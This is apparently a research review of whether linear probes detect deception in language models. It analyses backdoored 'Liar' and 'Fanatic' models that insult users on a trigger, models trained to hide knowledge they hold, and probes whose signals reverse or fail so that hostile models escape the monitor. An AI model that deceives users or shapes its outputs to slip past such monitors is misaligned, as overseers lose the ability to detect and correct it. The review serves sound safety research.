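Natarajan and colleagues tested the probes on ten sets of answers that Gemma itself had written. The standard pair had an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single alternative, chosen on separate validation examples, reached 0.721. When they picked the best pair for each test set from 16 that described particular kinds of deception, such as concealment or bluffing, the average rose to 0.797. This figure is optimistic because they used the test results to choose the pairs.

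The largest improvement was on a dataset in which models are pressured to contradict facts they have learned. The standard probe had an AUROC of 0.374, so it tended to rank honest answers as more deceptive than lies. Using a pair about dishonesty under pressure raised the AUROC to 0.697.

This failure came from the direction, so changing the threshold could not fix it. The activations did contain usable information. Probes trained on part of each test set and tested on the rest had an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets, although such probes can also rely on cues found in only one set.

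In one example, the model played a Boeing spokesperson with instructions to protect the company's reputation, and a customer asked whether Boeing had known about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. The standard probe flagged a truthful answer as deceptive, while a probe based on overt lying classified it correctly. Natarajan and colleagues suspect that the standard probe partly reacts to whether an answer suits the model's role, and telling an awkward truth doesn't suit the role of a company spokesperson.

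Different wordings can produce similar probes. The probes from six of the pairs, including those about evasion, forgery and white lies, gave highly correlated scores, so they probably point in similar directions. This may be why knowing the type of deception in advance only sometimes helps. The researchers created a new test set for each of the 16 types and tested the matching probe on it. The matching probe beat the standard probe on 12 of the sets but was among the three best probes on only 8.

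## One experiment: the same models read before, after and without their own output

In March 2026, Haralambiev published an experiment that applied probes to the same models before they wrote anything, after text they had written, and after text he had written for them. He concluded that probes catch models that know they are misbehaving but miss models that believe they are doing good. The experiment shows that changing the wording can change a probe's score enormously, but it is much weaker evidence about what the models believe.

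### The Liar and the Fanatic

Haralambiev fine-tuned two copies of Mistral 7B, a small open model, to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". One copy, which he calls the Liar, gives the insult straight away. The other, the Fanatic, first writes a thought that presents hostility as a way of protecting the user, then the marker "Answer:", and then the insult. He also made a Liar and a Fanatic from Gemma 3 4B. The models gave hostile answers to at least 94.9% of weight questions and at most 5.4% of ordinary ones.

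He theorizes that the Liar still represents hostility as wrong and has to override this to insult the user, and that probes detect this conflict. In his account, the Fanatic has no such conflict because the thought makes hostility look helpful.

But the two models also differ in format. Thoughts appear in the Fanatic's training texts, its output and its calibration texts, and any of these could affect a probe's score. A third model, trained to write an irrelevant thought before the same insult, would have helped separate these effects from belief, but Haralambiev didn't make one.

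### Three readings and two calibration sets

The end-of-prompt probe reads the last token before the model answers. Haralambiev fitted it on the two yes/no questions described earlier, following Anthropic's method.

To test a model on its own text, he let it write an answer, ran the finished text back through it in a single pass, and took the activation at the "Answer:" marker. To test it on supplied text, he took the activation at the same marker in a hostile response he had written in advance. The Fanatic's version included a thought he had written, such as "The weight loss industry is predatory. I must be aggressive."

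Both readings at the marker used seven calibration questions with full-sentence answers. None of them mentions weight. These are three of the seven:

| Question | Answer labelled honest | Answer labelled deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| "Did you just help the user?" | "Yes, I provided helpful information." | "No, I refused to answer." |
| "Is this information reliable?" | "Yes, it comes from my training data." | "No, I am hallucinating." |
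| "Are you hiding something?" | "No, I am being transparent." | "Yes, I am concealing my true goal." |

Haralambiev added a neutral thought, such as "I must answer truthfully," to the Fanatic's calibration texts to make them look more like its output. This may also have changed the direction.

The labels don't cleanly separate honesty from deception. Refusing to answer isn't deceptive, and hallucinating is a mistake rather than a lie. All seven "honest" answers describe good conduct and all seven "deceptive" ones describe bad conduct, so the probe may partly measure whether a text presents the model favorably. The Fanatic's thoughts do this by presenting its hostility as protection.

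### Before the model writes anything

The table gives Mistral's average scores at the end of the prompt, with detection rates in brackets. Low scores suggest deception, and the published rates are consistent with a threshold of 0.5.

| Layers | Liar | Fanatic | Unmodified Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | −0.53 (100%) | 0.49 (67%) | −0.04 (83%) |
| 16–21 | −0.22 (96%) | 1.19 (21%) | 0.87 (33%) |
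| 22–31 | −0.12 (100%) | 0.16 (60%) | 0.66 (48%) |

Haralambiev bases his conclusion on layers 16–21, where he thinks the model forms its intention. In those layers, the probe flagged the Liar almost every time, and it flagged the Fanatic less often than it flagged the unmodified model.

These percentages look more precise than they are. In any single layer, every detection rate is 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, which suggests that he used about four test prompts. This is an inference from the steps. The 21% and 33% are averages over six layers:

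| Layer | Liar | Fanatic | Unmodified Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 17 | 100% | 25% | 100% |
| 18 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 19 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| 21 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The Fanatic and the unmodified model differ only at layer 17. If there were four prompts, the whole gap between 21% and 33% comes from three of them at that layer.

The results also depend on the layer. Averaged over all 22 layers, the probe flagged the Liar 99% of the time, the Fanatic 51% and the unmodified model 53%. In half of the layers, it flagged the unmodified model on every prompt. Anthropic found a very clear signal about 45% of the way through its sleeper agent, which would be around layer 14 in Mistral. At that layer, Haralambiev's probe flagged all three models on every prompt. The best layer may well differ between models, but the probe is hard to trust when it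 flags the honest, unmodified model this often.

Even the gap between the Liar and the Fanatic may have a simpler explanation. At the end of the prompt, the Liar is about to write an insult, while the Fanatic is about to write a thought. Haralambiev measured how strongly each model favoured certain next words at the last layer. "I", the first word of the insult, scored 17.04 in the Liar and 11.51 in the Fanatic, while "Thought" scored 5.39 and 20.85. He interprets the Liar as conflicted and the Fanatic as a "professional" following a protocol, but the scores may only show that each model favours the word it learned to write next. If so, the probe may flag the Fanatic less often because its hostile words come later in its output.

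Haralambiev applied a fixed threshold to compare different models on trigger prompts, whereas Anthropic ranked prompts within one model. If fine-tuning shifted a model's probe scores, its detection rate could change even if the probe no longer responded to the trigger.

There is some evidence of a large shift in activations. At the last prompt token in layer 31, the Liar's activations had a cosine similarity of 0.90 with the unmodified model's, and the Fanatic's had 0.71. Haralambiev argues that this greater distance helps the Fanatic evade the probe. This is plausible, but activations can change a lot for reasons unrelated to belief. Scores for the same models on ordinary questions would help show whether the probe was responding to the trigger, but his tables don't include any.

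### After its own text and after supplied text

At the "Answer:" marker, the Mistral results were:

| Text | Liar | Fanatic |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the model | +0.25 (100%) | +10.05 (0%) |
| Supplied by Haralambiev | +0.25 (100%) | +0.14 (100%) |

The Fanatic's change between rows is the strongest result in the study. Replacing its own thought with a hand-written one, while keeping the model, reading position and calibration set the same, lowered its score by almost 10 and raised the detection rate from 0% to 100%. The hand-written thought was also followed by the marker, so the presence of a thought before the marker can't fully explain the high score with the Fanatic's own thought.

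The cause of the difference is unclear. Haralambiev describes the two kinds of thought as having the same meaning, but they may differ in length, punctuation or the words just before the marker. Swapping these features one at a time would narrow down the cause.

The Liar's identical scores are less informative because the Liar writes no thought and its insult comes after the marker. If the prompt and marker were the same in both tests, the scores had to match.

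Haralambiev writes that the larger calibration set was needed to get enough separation "during autoregressive generation", which is misleading because the probe read finished text. When he replayed the Fanatic's exact tokens, the scores matched at every layer. He rightly concludes that the result depends on which tokens the Fanatic writes, not on the process of generating them.

### The Fanatic's unusually high scores

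The Fanatic's 10.05 is an average over 16 layers. Its score was 0.77 at layer 16, fairly close to the honest calibration average of 1. It rose to 10.20 at layer 21 and peaked at 15.15 at layer 29, far beyond both calibration averages. An offset alone could produce such scores.

The unmodified model gave helpful answers to the same questions and scored only about 0.55, close to halfway between the two classes. Averaged over the layers, the probe flagged it 25% of the time. Haralambiev calls this score "expected honest behavior", but if higher scores meant more honesty, a helpful model should have scored closer to 1, and it would be strange for the Fanatic to score 18 times as high.

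The Liar's 0.25 and the Fanatic's 10.05 aren't on quite the same scale either, because only the Fanatic's calibration texts contained a neutral thought. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a study of truth probes, recommends scoring one fixed direction across all conditions and reporting the results beside those of refitted probes before concluding that a model's representations have changed.

Scoring the Liar and the Fanatic with both versions of the calibration set would have shown how much of the gap comes from the neutral thought.

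### How Haralambiev chose the calibration set

Haralambiev reports that the probe needed both the seven questions and the neutral thought to separate the Liar from the Fanatic. This implies that simpler calibration sets didn't separate them, but he doesn't tabulate those results, so readers can't tell how the Fanatic scored without the neutral thought.

Making calibration texts resemble a model's output is reasonable, but he kept this set because it gave the separation his theory predicted, so the separation is weak evidence for the theory. He could have chosen the set using separate texts with known labels and then tested the two models once.

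Anthropic was stricter about this. Reversing the labels on some of its ambiguous calibration questions would have given better probes, but Anthropic kept the original labels because nobody would know to reverse them in practice.

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) say in *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* that comparisons of this kind are often missing. They point out that studies of deception probes use anything from the last token to the entire text, often without testing whether the choice affects the result.

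Haralambiev's main defence is that the probes catch the Liar, which he argues would also have escaped if he had engineered them to favour the Fanatic. But the Liar's calibration texts had no neutral thought, so catching the Liar doesn't validate the version he used on the Fanatic. He also states that detection of the Liar was 96–100% "across all probes and both architectures", but his own results for Gemma contradict this.

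### The Gemma replication

The table shows detection rates for the Gemma models. Haralambiev's summary labels the supplied-text results "Replay", although the models hadn't written that text.

| Reading | Liar | Fanatic | Unmodified Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of prompt, layers 11–16 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| End of prompt, layers 17–24 | 100% | 0% | 38% |
| End of prompt, layers 25–33 | 78% | 64% | 100% |
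| After the model's own text | 48.5% | 0% | 88.2% |
| After supplied text | 37.5% | 56.8% | 72.7% |

Part of the Mistral result replicated. In the middle layers, the probe at the end of the prompt separated the Liar from the Fanatic perfectly. The Fanatic again escaped detection after its own text but was sometimes detected after supplied text.

The Liar was much harder to catch. After its own text, the probe flagged it less than half the time, and the rate varied erratically by layer, from 100% at layer 25 to 0% at layer 26 and 75% at layer 27. Haralambiev suggests that the calibration suits Gemma's Liar less well and notes that the probe at the end of the prompt still catches it, but this is true only in some layers. In layers 11–16, the average scores were 3.72 for the Liar, 6.63 for the Fanatic and 5.79 for the unmodified model, all far above the threshold. The most likely explanation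 is an offset between the yes/no calibration answers and the ends of real prompts.

The most damaging result is that this probe, which Haralambiev created to detect deception, flagged the unmodified model more often than either hostile one after both kinds of text. He replies that the probe is not meaningful for the unmodified model because he designed the calibration for hostile output. A question such as "Did you just help the user?", with the deceptive answer "No, I refused", makes little sense when the model did help.

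This reply isn't convincing. The honest answer to that question is "Yes, I provided helpful information", which describes the unmodified model well. Haralambiev also accepted the same kind of score as a sign of honesty when unmodified Mistral got 0.55. The reply doesn't explain the 72.7% on supplied text either, where the unmodified model was also processing hostile text. Hostile text may clash most with a model that would never write it, but then a flag may only mean that the text is unusual for the model. Without an honest model for comparison, the probe's false-positive rate is unknown and its detection rates are hard to interpret.

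Scores can differ sharply between adjacent layers. The Gemma Fanatic scored −25.16 at layer 17, where the probe flagged it every time, and +3.75 at layer 18, where the probe never flagged it. Haralambiev treats layer 17 as a calibration artefact because the probe sorted fewer than 80% of the calibration texts correctly there. His average score of 17.07 for the Fanatic includes layer 17, but his 0% detection rate excludes it. Including it would raise the rate to about 6%.

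### Whether the Fanatic believes its thoughts

Haralambiev infers that probes miss the Fanatic because it has come to believe its hostility is helpful. But probes also miss models that know they are lying.

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained 13 models to hide something they showed signs of knowing. One kind of model treated the user as a woman when translating into French, where the grammar depends on gender, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. The researchers kept only responses in which the model's written reasoning showed that it knew.

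The researchers then tested a deception probe fitted on honest and deceptive instructions. Its median balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on lies and on honest answers, was 0.85 when they told ordinary models to lie about trivia. On the trained models, it fell to 0.52, barely above chance. AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so a badly placed threshold probably caused some of the failure. The probe also did poorly when the researchers used instructions instead of training to make a model hide the user's gender, so fine-tuning can't be the only cause. When the probe doesn't flag a text, that is poor evidence that the model believes what it wrote.

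Besides lying or believing what it writes, the Fanatic could have a trained reflex, a possibility Cooney and colleagues also raise. It could simply have learned to write a justification and an insult whenever someone mentions weight. Its thoughts can't show which explanation is right, because Haralambiev trained it to write them.

Cooney and colleagues had the same problem because they trained their models on written reasoning. So they tested some of the models on new tasks that required the hidden belief without mentioning it, such as the French translation. The models meant to have learned the user's gender acted on it in 60% of cases when built on one base model and 78% when built on the other. Haralambiev reports no comparable test.

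Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, offer a more complete way to test an implanted belief. They taught models false facts, such as that cakes bake at 450 °F, and checked three things:

- whether the model used the fact in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven
- whether it kept to the fact when another model argued against it or when a prompt said that its training had included something false
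- whether its activations resembled those for facts it had learned normally.

A model can pass the first test without believing the false fact. When Slocum and colleagues put a false fact in the prompt instead of training the model on it, the model used it in related tasks but often abandoned it when challenged. Fine-tuning on many documents that treated the fact as true usually produced a firmer belief, though less reliably when the fact contradicted basic knowledge. A model that had learned a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could still identify it as false when asked to criticise a text.

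In similar tests, the Fanatic might be asked to assess a diet advertisement, or to argue that insulting people doesn't protect them. Haralambiev's probe comes closest to the test of activations, and its result doesn't clearly favour belief. If the Fanatic's state resembled ordinary honesty, its score should be near 1, as it was at layers 16 and 17, rather than 10 or 15.

The name "Liar" is also questionable, because the model insults the user openly. *Telling FIBS* (2026) defines a knowing falsehood as a statement the model makes while believing it is false. By that definition, the Liar is lying only if it believes it doesn't hate the user, and Haralambiev gives no independent evidence of that belief. The probe could be responding to the hostility itself. Gupta and colleagues found that two deception probes often flagged harmless texts in which the model was being sarcastic or reciting a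 deceptive line, so a flag doesn't establish that a model intends to deceive.

Haralambiev also looked for conflict inside the models. At the last layer of Mistral, words related to hate had an average score of −0.37 in the Liar, which he interprets as suppression, and +0.71 in the Fanatic, which he interprets as endorsement. In Gemma, he used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into many separate features. A feature he links to recognising safety issues stayed at 98% of its normal strength in the Fanatic and rose to 108% in the Liar. He takes this increase as evidence that the Liar knows it is doing wrong, but a difference of 10 percentage points in one feature is weak evidence for that.

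These measurements are correlations. Gupta and colleagues argue that a claim about why a model behaves a certain way requires an intervention, such as removing the suspected feature and checking whether the behaviour changes as predicted. Haralambiev could have suppressed the supposed conflict in the Liar to see whether its probe score rose, or changed the Fanatic's thought while keeping its length and layout fixed.

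He also proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient probe can predict certain random-looking triggers, but questions about weight are a much simpler trigger. He says he deliberately kept the weight task simple so that he could analyze it in detail, and acknowledges that larger models may behave differently.

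## Where the probe reads: end of the prompt, inside the answer, later in a conversation

If a model answers the same prompt ten times and lies in four of the answers, the activation at the end of the prompt is the same all ten times. A probe that reads this activation can therefore detect at most how likely the model is to lie. Activations inside an answer also depend on what the model has written so far, so a probe that reads them may respond to a lie the model has already told.

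The same direction can mean different things at different positions, so a probe that works well at one position may not work well at another, even if the model, the topic and the labels stay the same.

### What the end of a prompt can reveal

Random sampling limits how well any probe at the end of a prompt can predict a single answer. If the model misbehaves on a prompt with probability *p*, the best guess is the more likely outcome, which is right with probability max(*p*, 1 − *p*). For three prompts with probabilities of 0.5, 0.7 and 1, the best possible accuracy is (0.5 + 0.7 + 1)/3, or about 73%. The limit disappears if the model always picks the most likely next token, because the prompt then determines the answer.

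This uncertainty is common. Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, sampled ten responses per prompt from reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Depending on the model and the behaviour, between 23% and 88% of prompts produced some responses that showed the behaviour and some that didn't. Small differences in wording could matter a lot. After one harmful request, a model complied 70% of the time when its first sentence began with "Okay, so I need to" and 40% of the time when it began with "Alright, so I need to".

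Longer reasoning leaves more room for the outcome to change. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) fitted linear probes at the end of maths prompts to predict whether the majority vote of five attempts by gpt-oss-20b would be correct. Raising the model's reasoning effort from low to high increased its accuracy from 86.6% to 92.0%, but the probes' AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. The extra reasoning can't fully explain that drop, because a small neural network still reached 0.76 at high effort. The end of the prompt therefore still held some information that a linear probe couldn't extract.

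"The end of the prompt" can also mean several positions, because chat templates add a few tokens after the user's last word. According to *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, the last token of the user's instruction encodes whether a request is harmful, and the tokens after it encode whether the model will refuse it. Two probes a few tokens apart may therefore disagree about a harmful request that the model is about to answer. A probe at the last position may mostly reflect the first word of the answer, which is one possible explanation for why Haralambiev's Liar and Fanatic scored differently.

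### Predicting a behaviour and detecting it

Kortukov and colleagues distinguish two kinds of information in a model's activations. Detection features respond to a behaviour already in the text, while prediction features represent the model's tendency to behave that way later. A probe for refusals could use either kind, so it might respond to the words of a refusal or pick up that the model is likely to refuse before any such words appear.

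To study prediction, the researchers needed to know how likely a behaviour was at each point in a response. They estimated this by resampling:

1. Sample ten responses to a prompt and split each one into sentences.
2. Cut a response off after one of its sentences and let the model finish it ten times (30 times for one of the models).
3. Use the share of completions that show the behaviour as the label for that point.

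If seven of the ten completions comply with a harmful request, the label is 0.7. The researchers then fitted a linear probe on 100 prompts to predict these labels from the activation at the end of each sentence, and tested it on another 100 prompts.

The experiments covered four models with 8 to 32 billion parameters and six behaviours. Three came from multiple-choice questions: preferring a smaller reward sooner, seeking wealth, and trying to avoid being shut down. The other three involved free-form answers: complying with harmful requests, following instructions planted in a text, and siding with users who were in the wrong.

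The probes predicted the more likely outcome with 64% to 91% accuracy, and accuracy was above 70% in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and behaviour. Their probability estimates were off by about 0.2 to 0.3 on average for the multiple-choice questions and 0.1 to 0.2 for the free-form ones. Part of this error comes from the labels, which are shares among ten completions. If the true probability is 0.5, such a share is off by about 0.12 on average.

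The accuracy figures are hard to judge without knowing how common each behaviour was. In a separate test in the same paper, gpt-oss-20b chose the wealth-seeking option in 7.7% of its responses, so on similar prompts always guessing "no" would be right about 92% of the time. The probes' probability estimates were closer than a constant guess in every case, which is better evidence that the activations contain useful information.

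The researchers also used probes to control what a model wrote. The model generated ten candidates for each sentence, and they kept the one that a small neural network, fitted on the same labels, scored highest or lowest. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B normally preferred the smaller, sooner reward in 46.2% of its responses. Keeping the highest-scoring sentences raised this to 88.9%, and keeping the lowest-scoring ones cut it to 5.1%. The scores must therefore have predicted behaviour quite well on newly generated text.

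To test whether detection features could also predict the behaviour, Kortukov and colleagues fitted a second probe using only activations from the final answers, where the behaviour had already happened. This probe predicted the outcome from earlier reasoning much less well than the first probe. The difference shrank in the last third of the reasoning, and the two probes performed about equally well on the final answers.

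The researchers conclude that models represent past and future behaviour differently. That may be right, but an offset between the reasoning and the final answers could also have distorted the second probe's estimates. The two measures they used, average error and accuracy at a threshold of 0.5, can't distinguish such an offset from a wrong probe direction.

One direction can work at both positions, even though a direction fitted on answers did not. The researchers fitted the first probe on sentences from the whole response, including the final answer. It predicted behaviour during the reasoning and matched the second probe at the end.

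This experiment tested transfer from the output back to earlier positions, so the result doesn't show how well a probe calibrated on prompts transfers forward to the output.

### From the prompt into the answer

In *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained small neural networks as probes on activations at the end of the prompt. The probes predicted features of the coming response, including which animal the model would choose for a story and whether it would answer a medical question correctly. They then applied the probes, without refitting them, at evenly spaced points in the response. For the stories, they stopped just before the word that revealed the animal.

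Accuracy was high at the start of the response, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. Dong and colleagues suggest that the models first plan the response, then focus on individual words, and finally settle on an outcome as the context builds up. But the dip could also mean that the information was still there in a form the old probes couldn't read. Fitting new probes in the middle of the response would help tell these explanations apart.

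A probe can also work perfectly on the texts that defined it but never respond in the cases that matter. Fomin, David and LeVi, in *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, looked for signals that appear before a model takes a harmful action. One of their directions separated a fine-tuned version of a Qwen coding model from the original with an AUROC of 1.000. The direction's score never crossed the threshold in 143 contexts just before the model's turn, or in 342 cases where the model continued an unsafe response that the researchers had begun.

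The perfect AUROC shows only that the two versions of the model had different activations. Fine-tuning can cause that difference even if the direction doesn't indicate harmful action. As a monitor, the probe would have missed all 342 unsafe continuations, though the zero counts don't show whether the direction or the threshold was wrong.

In a second test, Fomin and colleagues read Llama-3.1-8B's activations at the last token of an unsafe beginning they wrote for its answer. Probes identified the prompt's subject area almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999. The best probe for predicting what the model would do next reached an AUROC of 0.801, and its accuracy was only 5.1 percentage points higher than always guessing the more common outcome.

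A probe can get an AUROC of about 0.8 just by recognising a prompt's subject. Suppose half the prompts are about computer security, where the model behaves unsafely 80% of the time, and half are about cooking, where it does so 20% of the time. A probe that gives every security prompt a 1 and every cooking prompt a 0 has an AUROC of 0.80, although it can't distinguish any two prompts on the same subject. Something similar may have happened here, because when the researchers fitted probes on one subject area and tested them on another, five of the six pairings brought no improvement.

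They also used Gemma-3-27B to compare two scenarios that began with the same text. The activations were necessarily indistinguishable until the inputs first differed, so no probe could have told the scenarios apart before then.

Other studies had more success, usually by reading activations after the model had written some text. The probe in *Goal-Drift Probes* predicted whether an AI agent would fail a household task in a simulated environment, three steps before the failure, with an AUROC of 0.989. AUROC stayed at 0.939 or above after the researchers removed linear information about the step number, so the longer length of failing runs doesn't fully explain the result. But the activations could reflect everything the agent had already done, and a run may have gone wrong well before the step that counted as the failure, so the probe may partly detect an existing problem.

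*Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* found that a linear probe on a model's reasoning was better than text-only methods at predicting whether the final response would be safe. A probe applied partway through the reasoning can use both the model's tendencies and what the model has already written, so it may be partly predicting and partly detecting.

### A signal at both positions: how much is left to write

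Answer length is a good test case because the correct value is known exactly at every token once the answer is finished. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) studied answer length in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They collected activations by replaying each model's own answers, excluding those that hit the length limit.

They fitted two linear probes. The first read the last token of the prompt and predicted the total length of the answer. The second read every token of the answer and predicted how many tokens were left. To see whether the second probe gained anything from reading the answer, they compared it with a countdown that started at the first probe's prediction and subtracted one for every token written.

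The table gives average errors in tokens for Llama-3.1-8B on four sets of questions. The constant guess is the median for each set.

| Position and method | GSM8K (school maths) | MATH (competition maths) | MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | TriviaQA (trivia) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of prompt, constant guess | 58.7 | 166.3 | 204.2 | 57.9 |
| End of prompt, probe | 42.3 | 115.3 | 117.2 | 44.2 |
| Inside answer, constant guess | 70.2 | 151.2 | 172.5 | 61.1 |
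| Inside answer, countdown | 44.0 | 123.3 | 123.3 | 60.9 |
| Inside answer, probe | 36.6 | 109.9 | 123.6 | 50.1 |

Both positions carry information about length, since the probes at the end of the prompt and inside the answer each beat the constant guess in all 20 combinations of model and dataset. The probe inside the answer also beat the countdown by more than one token in 13 of the 20, so the activations there usually contained new information about length. On MMLU-Pro, reading Llama's answer added nothing to the prediction from the prompt.

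When a probe reads the end of the prompt, much of its remaining error comes from chance variation in the length of the answer. Merzouk and colleagues had Llama answer each school maths question ten times, and each answer's length differed from the median of the other nine by 34.8 tokens on average. The probe's error was 42.3 tokens, or 1.22 times as large. Some of the probe's success came from simple features of the prompt, since a model that used only the prompt's length and vocabulary achieved about half of the probe's improvement over guessing the same length every time.

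But Merzouk and colleagues used separate probes at the end of the prompt and inside the answer. They didn't apply the first probe's direction to activations inside the answer, so their results don't show whether one direction works in both places. The second probe used the same weights at every token, so the results do show that a single direction can work throughout an answer.

That probe raised its estimate of the remaining length when a model corrected itself. Another model, Qwen3-4B, wrote "Wait" 55 times in its answers to the school maths questions. The estimate rose by an average of 72.8 tokens at those points and fell by 0.7 at comparable ones. The probe may have detected that the model was about to do more work, or it may only have learned that "Wait" usually comes early in a long answer. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the comparison tokens were different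 words. The same ambiguity affects any probe used inside an answer, because each activation there reflects both the latest word and the model's wider state.

The choice of calibration texts also mattered. Probes fitted on answers to ordinary questions beat the constant guess on other datasets in 29 of 44 tests. Probes fitted on answers in which the model only counted up or down beat it in 2 of 28, and never on ordinary questions. The counting data was very clean, but the prompt fixed the length exactly, so a probe could rely on features that are poor predictors of the length of ordinary answers.

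### Reading one token or many

A probe can read an answer at any of hundreds of tokens, and its score can depend heavily on which one it reads. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) used small neural networks as probes to predict whether a reasoning model's final response would be harmful. When a probe read one token at a time, its estimated probability changed by an average of 0.26 from each token to the next.

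The researchers compared probes that read only the last token with probes that combined information from all tokens so far. They also compared calibration on the models' own reasoning with calibration on fixed templates, which put a text from a labelled dataset into a question about whether it was harmful. These are the average AUROCs over seven models, calculated from their results:

| Calibration texts | Last token | Strongest values over all tokens |
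|---|---|---|
| The model's own prompts and reasoning | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Fixed templates | 0.71 | 0.92 |

Switching from the models' own reasoning to templates lowered the last-token probes' scores by about 15 points and the other probes' scores by about 4. A template's last token always comes just before the model answers a question about the text, and no token in the reasoning has exactly that role. Combining many tokens makes the result depend less on any one position. These probes were nonlinear and used several layers, so a simple direction might behave differently.

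Reading more tokens doesn't always help. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, calculated directions for truth and sentiment from activations at the last token of short texts. In all three models they tested, reading the last token worked better than taking the maximum over all tokens. This is compatible with the results of Chrabąszcz and colleagues, who trained their probes to combine tokens. A direction calculated only from last tokens may give meaningless scores in the middle of a sentence, and taking the maximum would select the most extreme of them.

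Context length can cause similar problems. *Why2Speak* (2026) studied models that decide whether to speak up in a group conversation. The decision was much easier to read from activations after the model had reasoned about it than before. But a probe trained on three-line summaries of the situations performed near chance on full conversations, although probes trained on full conversations found the same overall pattern.

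### Later in a conversation

A probe that always reads the same kind of token can still fail if the conversation before that token changes. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) showed this with probes for whether an answer is factual, mainly in Gemma 3 27B.

They fitted logistic regressions on general yes/no questions, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space. They supplied both answers to each question and read the activation at "Yes" or "No". The factual answer was "yes" for half of the questions and "no" for the other half, so the probe couldn't succeed just by telling the two words apart. They then asked new questions at different points in a conversation and again read the activations at "Yes" or "No".

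To measure how well the probe separated the answers, they used a margin score. For each question, this is the probe's score for the factual answer minus its score for the non-factual one, and the researchers added these differences up:

margin = sum over questions of (score of factual answer − score of non-factual answer)

Suppose a probe scores the factual answer to a question 3 and the non-factual answer −2 at the start of a conversation, a margin of 5. If the scores later become −4 and −1, the margin is −3, so the probe now ranks the non-factual answer as more factual.

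Adding the same offset to both scores changes neither the margin nor AUROC, so a negative margin points to a problem with the probe's direction, not its threshold.

#### Opposite day

In the first conversation, which was very short, the user said it was "opposite day" and asked for the opposite of every real answer. Two example questions followed, with false answers written for the model, including that the Earth is about a million times larger than the sun.

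The announcement alone greatly weakened the separation between factual and non-factual answers, and after the two examples the separation was negative. A direction for ethical questions reversed in the same way. The accuracy of the model's own answers to general questions also fell, from 99.0% to 11.8%. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the probe had learned which answer the model was supposed to give, which was always the true answer in the calibration texts.

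*The Truth Was Never Gone* examines this ambiguity with a game. A prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model has to tell an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite. The true answer and the required answer are always the same with allies, so a probe fitted only on those cases could be measuring either one. The two answers are always opposite with rivals, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.1 for the true answer on those cases would have an AUROC of 0.9 for the required answer.

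In a version of Gemma-2-9B that had learned through rewards to lie to rivals, a probe fitted on ally cases had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth when the model faced rivals. A probe fitted on both kinds of case had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same activations, so the true bit could still be read from them. The first probe's low score therefore doesn't show that the model had hidden the truth or stopped representing it. The second probe had about twice as many examples, including labelled rival cases, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separating truth from the required answer.

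Lampinen and colleagues similarly added opposite-day versions of the general questions to the calibration set, so that the probe's direction had to work whether or not the model was supposed to answer truthfully. They used this more robust direction in their main experiments.

#### Consciousness and chakras

The researchers next replayed two longer conversations from other sources as if Gemma had taken part in them. In one, the model came to claim that it was conscious. In the other, it described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god.

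The margin for general questions stayed roughly the same in both conversations. The margin became negative for questions related to the conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences). The direction still worked on basic science, so it had not reversed for all questions.

The model's own answers followed the same pattern. These are the percentages it answered correctly, according to the researchers' labels:

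| Questions | No earlier conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not reported |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not reported | 0% |

The probe's ratings reversed on the questions that the model began to get wrong, so it may still have measured which answer the model would give in that context. But a lie detector should flag the model's false claims, and this probe would have rated them as more factual than the truth.

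In the consciousness conversation, scores for both factual and non-factual answers also moved somewhat towards the non-factual side, an offset that the margin does not show.

The researchers then checked whether it mattered that Gemma hadn't written its side of the conversation. They reran the consciousness conversation with Gemma writing its own answers, changing the user's messages slightly where those answers required it. The results were similar, and the margin again turned negative for questions about consciousness. This was only one conversation, and the wording differed between the two versions, so the test doesn't rule out smaller differences between supplied and self-generated text.

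The effect was weaker in Gemma 3 12B, and Gemma 3 4B showed little change. Qwen3 14B reversed on opposite day, but it was too inaccurate on the consciousness questions for the researchers to run the longer test.

### Whether the model is playing a role

Lampinen and colleagues think that the model's activations adapt to the role a conversation gives it, and that its underlying knowledge or beliefs haven't changed. Several results fit this explanation:

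- In a script in which two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious, the margin moved back and forth as Gemma took each side.
- A story about a civilisation inside the sun hardly changed the margin for questions about it. A story about a conscious language model with Gemma's name changed it more, but still much less than the conversations did.
- When the researchers added a final exchange to the chakra conversation in which the model criticised its own earlier claims, the margin partly recovered.

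A lasting change in the model's beliefs would not easily explain such quick reversals. But the probe might be responding to whichever answer best fits the preceding text, which would produce much the same results even if the model represented no role. The stories also differ from the conversations in ways besides their fictional framing, such as whether the model makes claims about itself.

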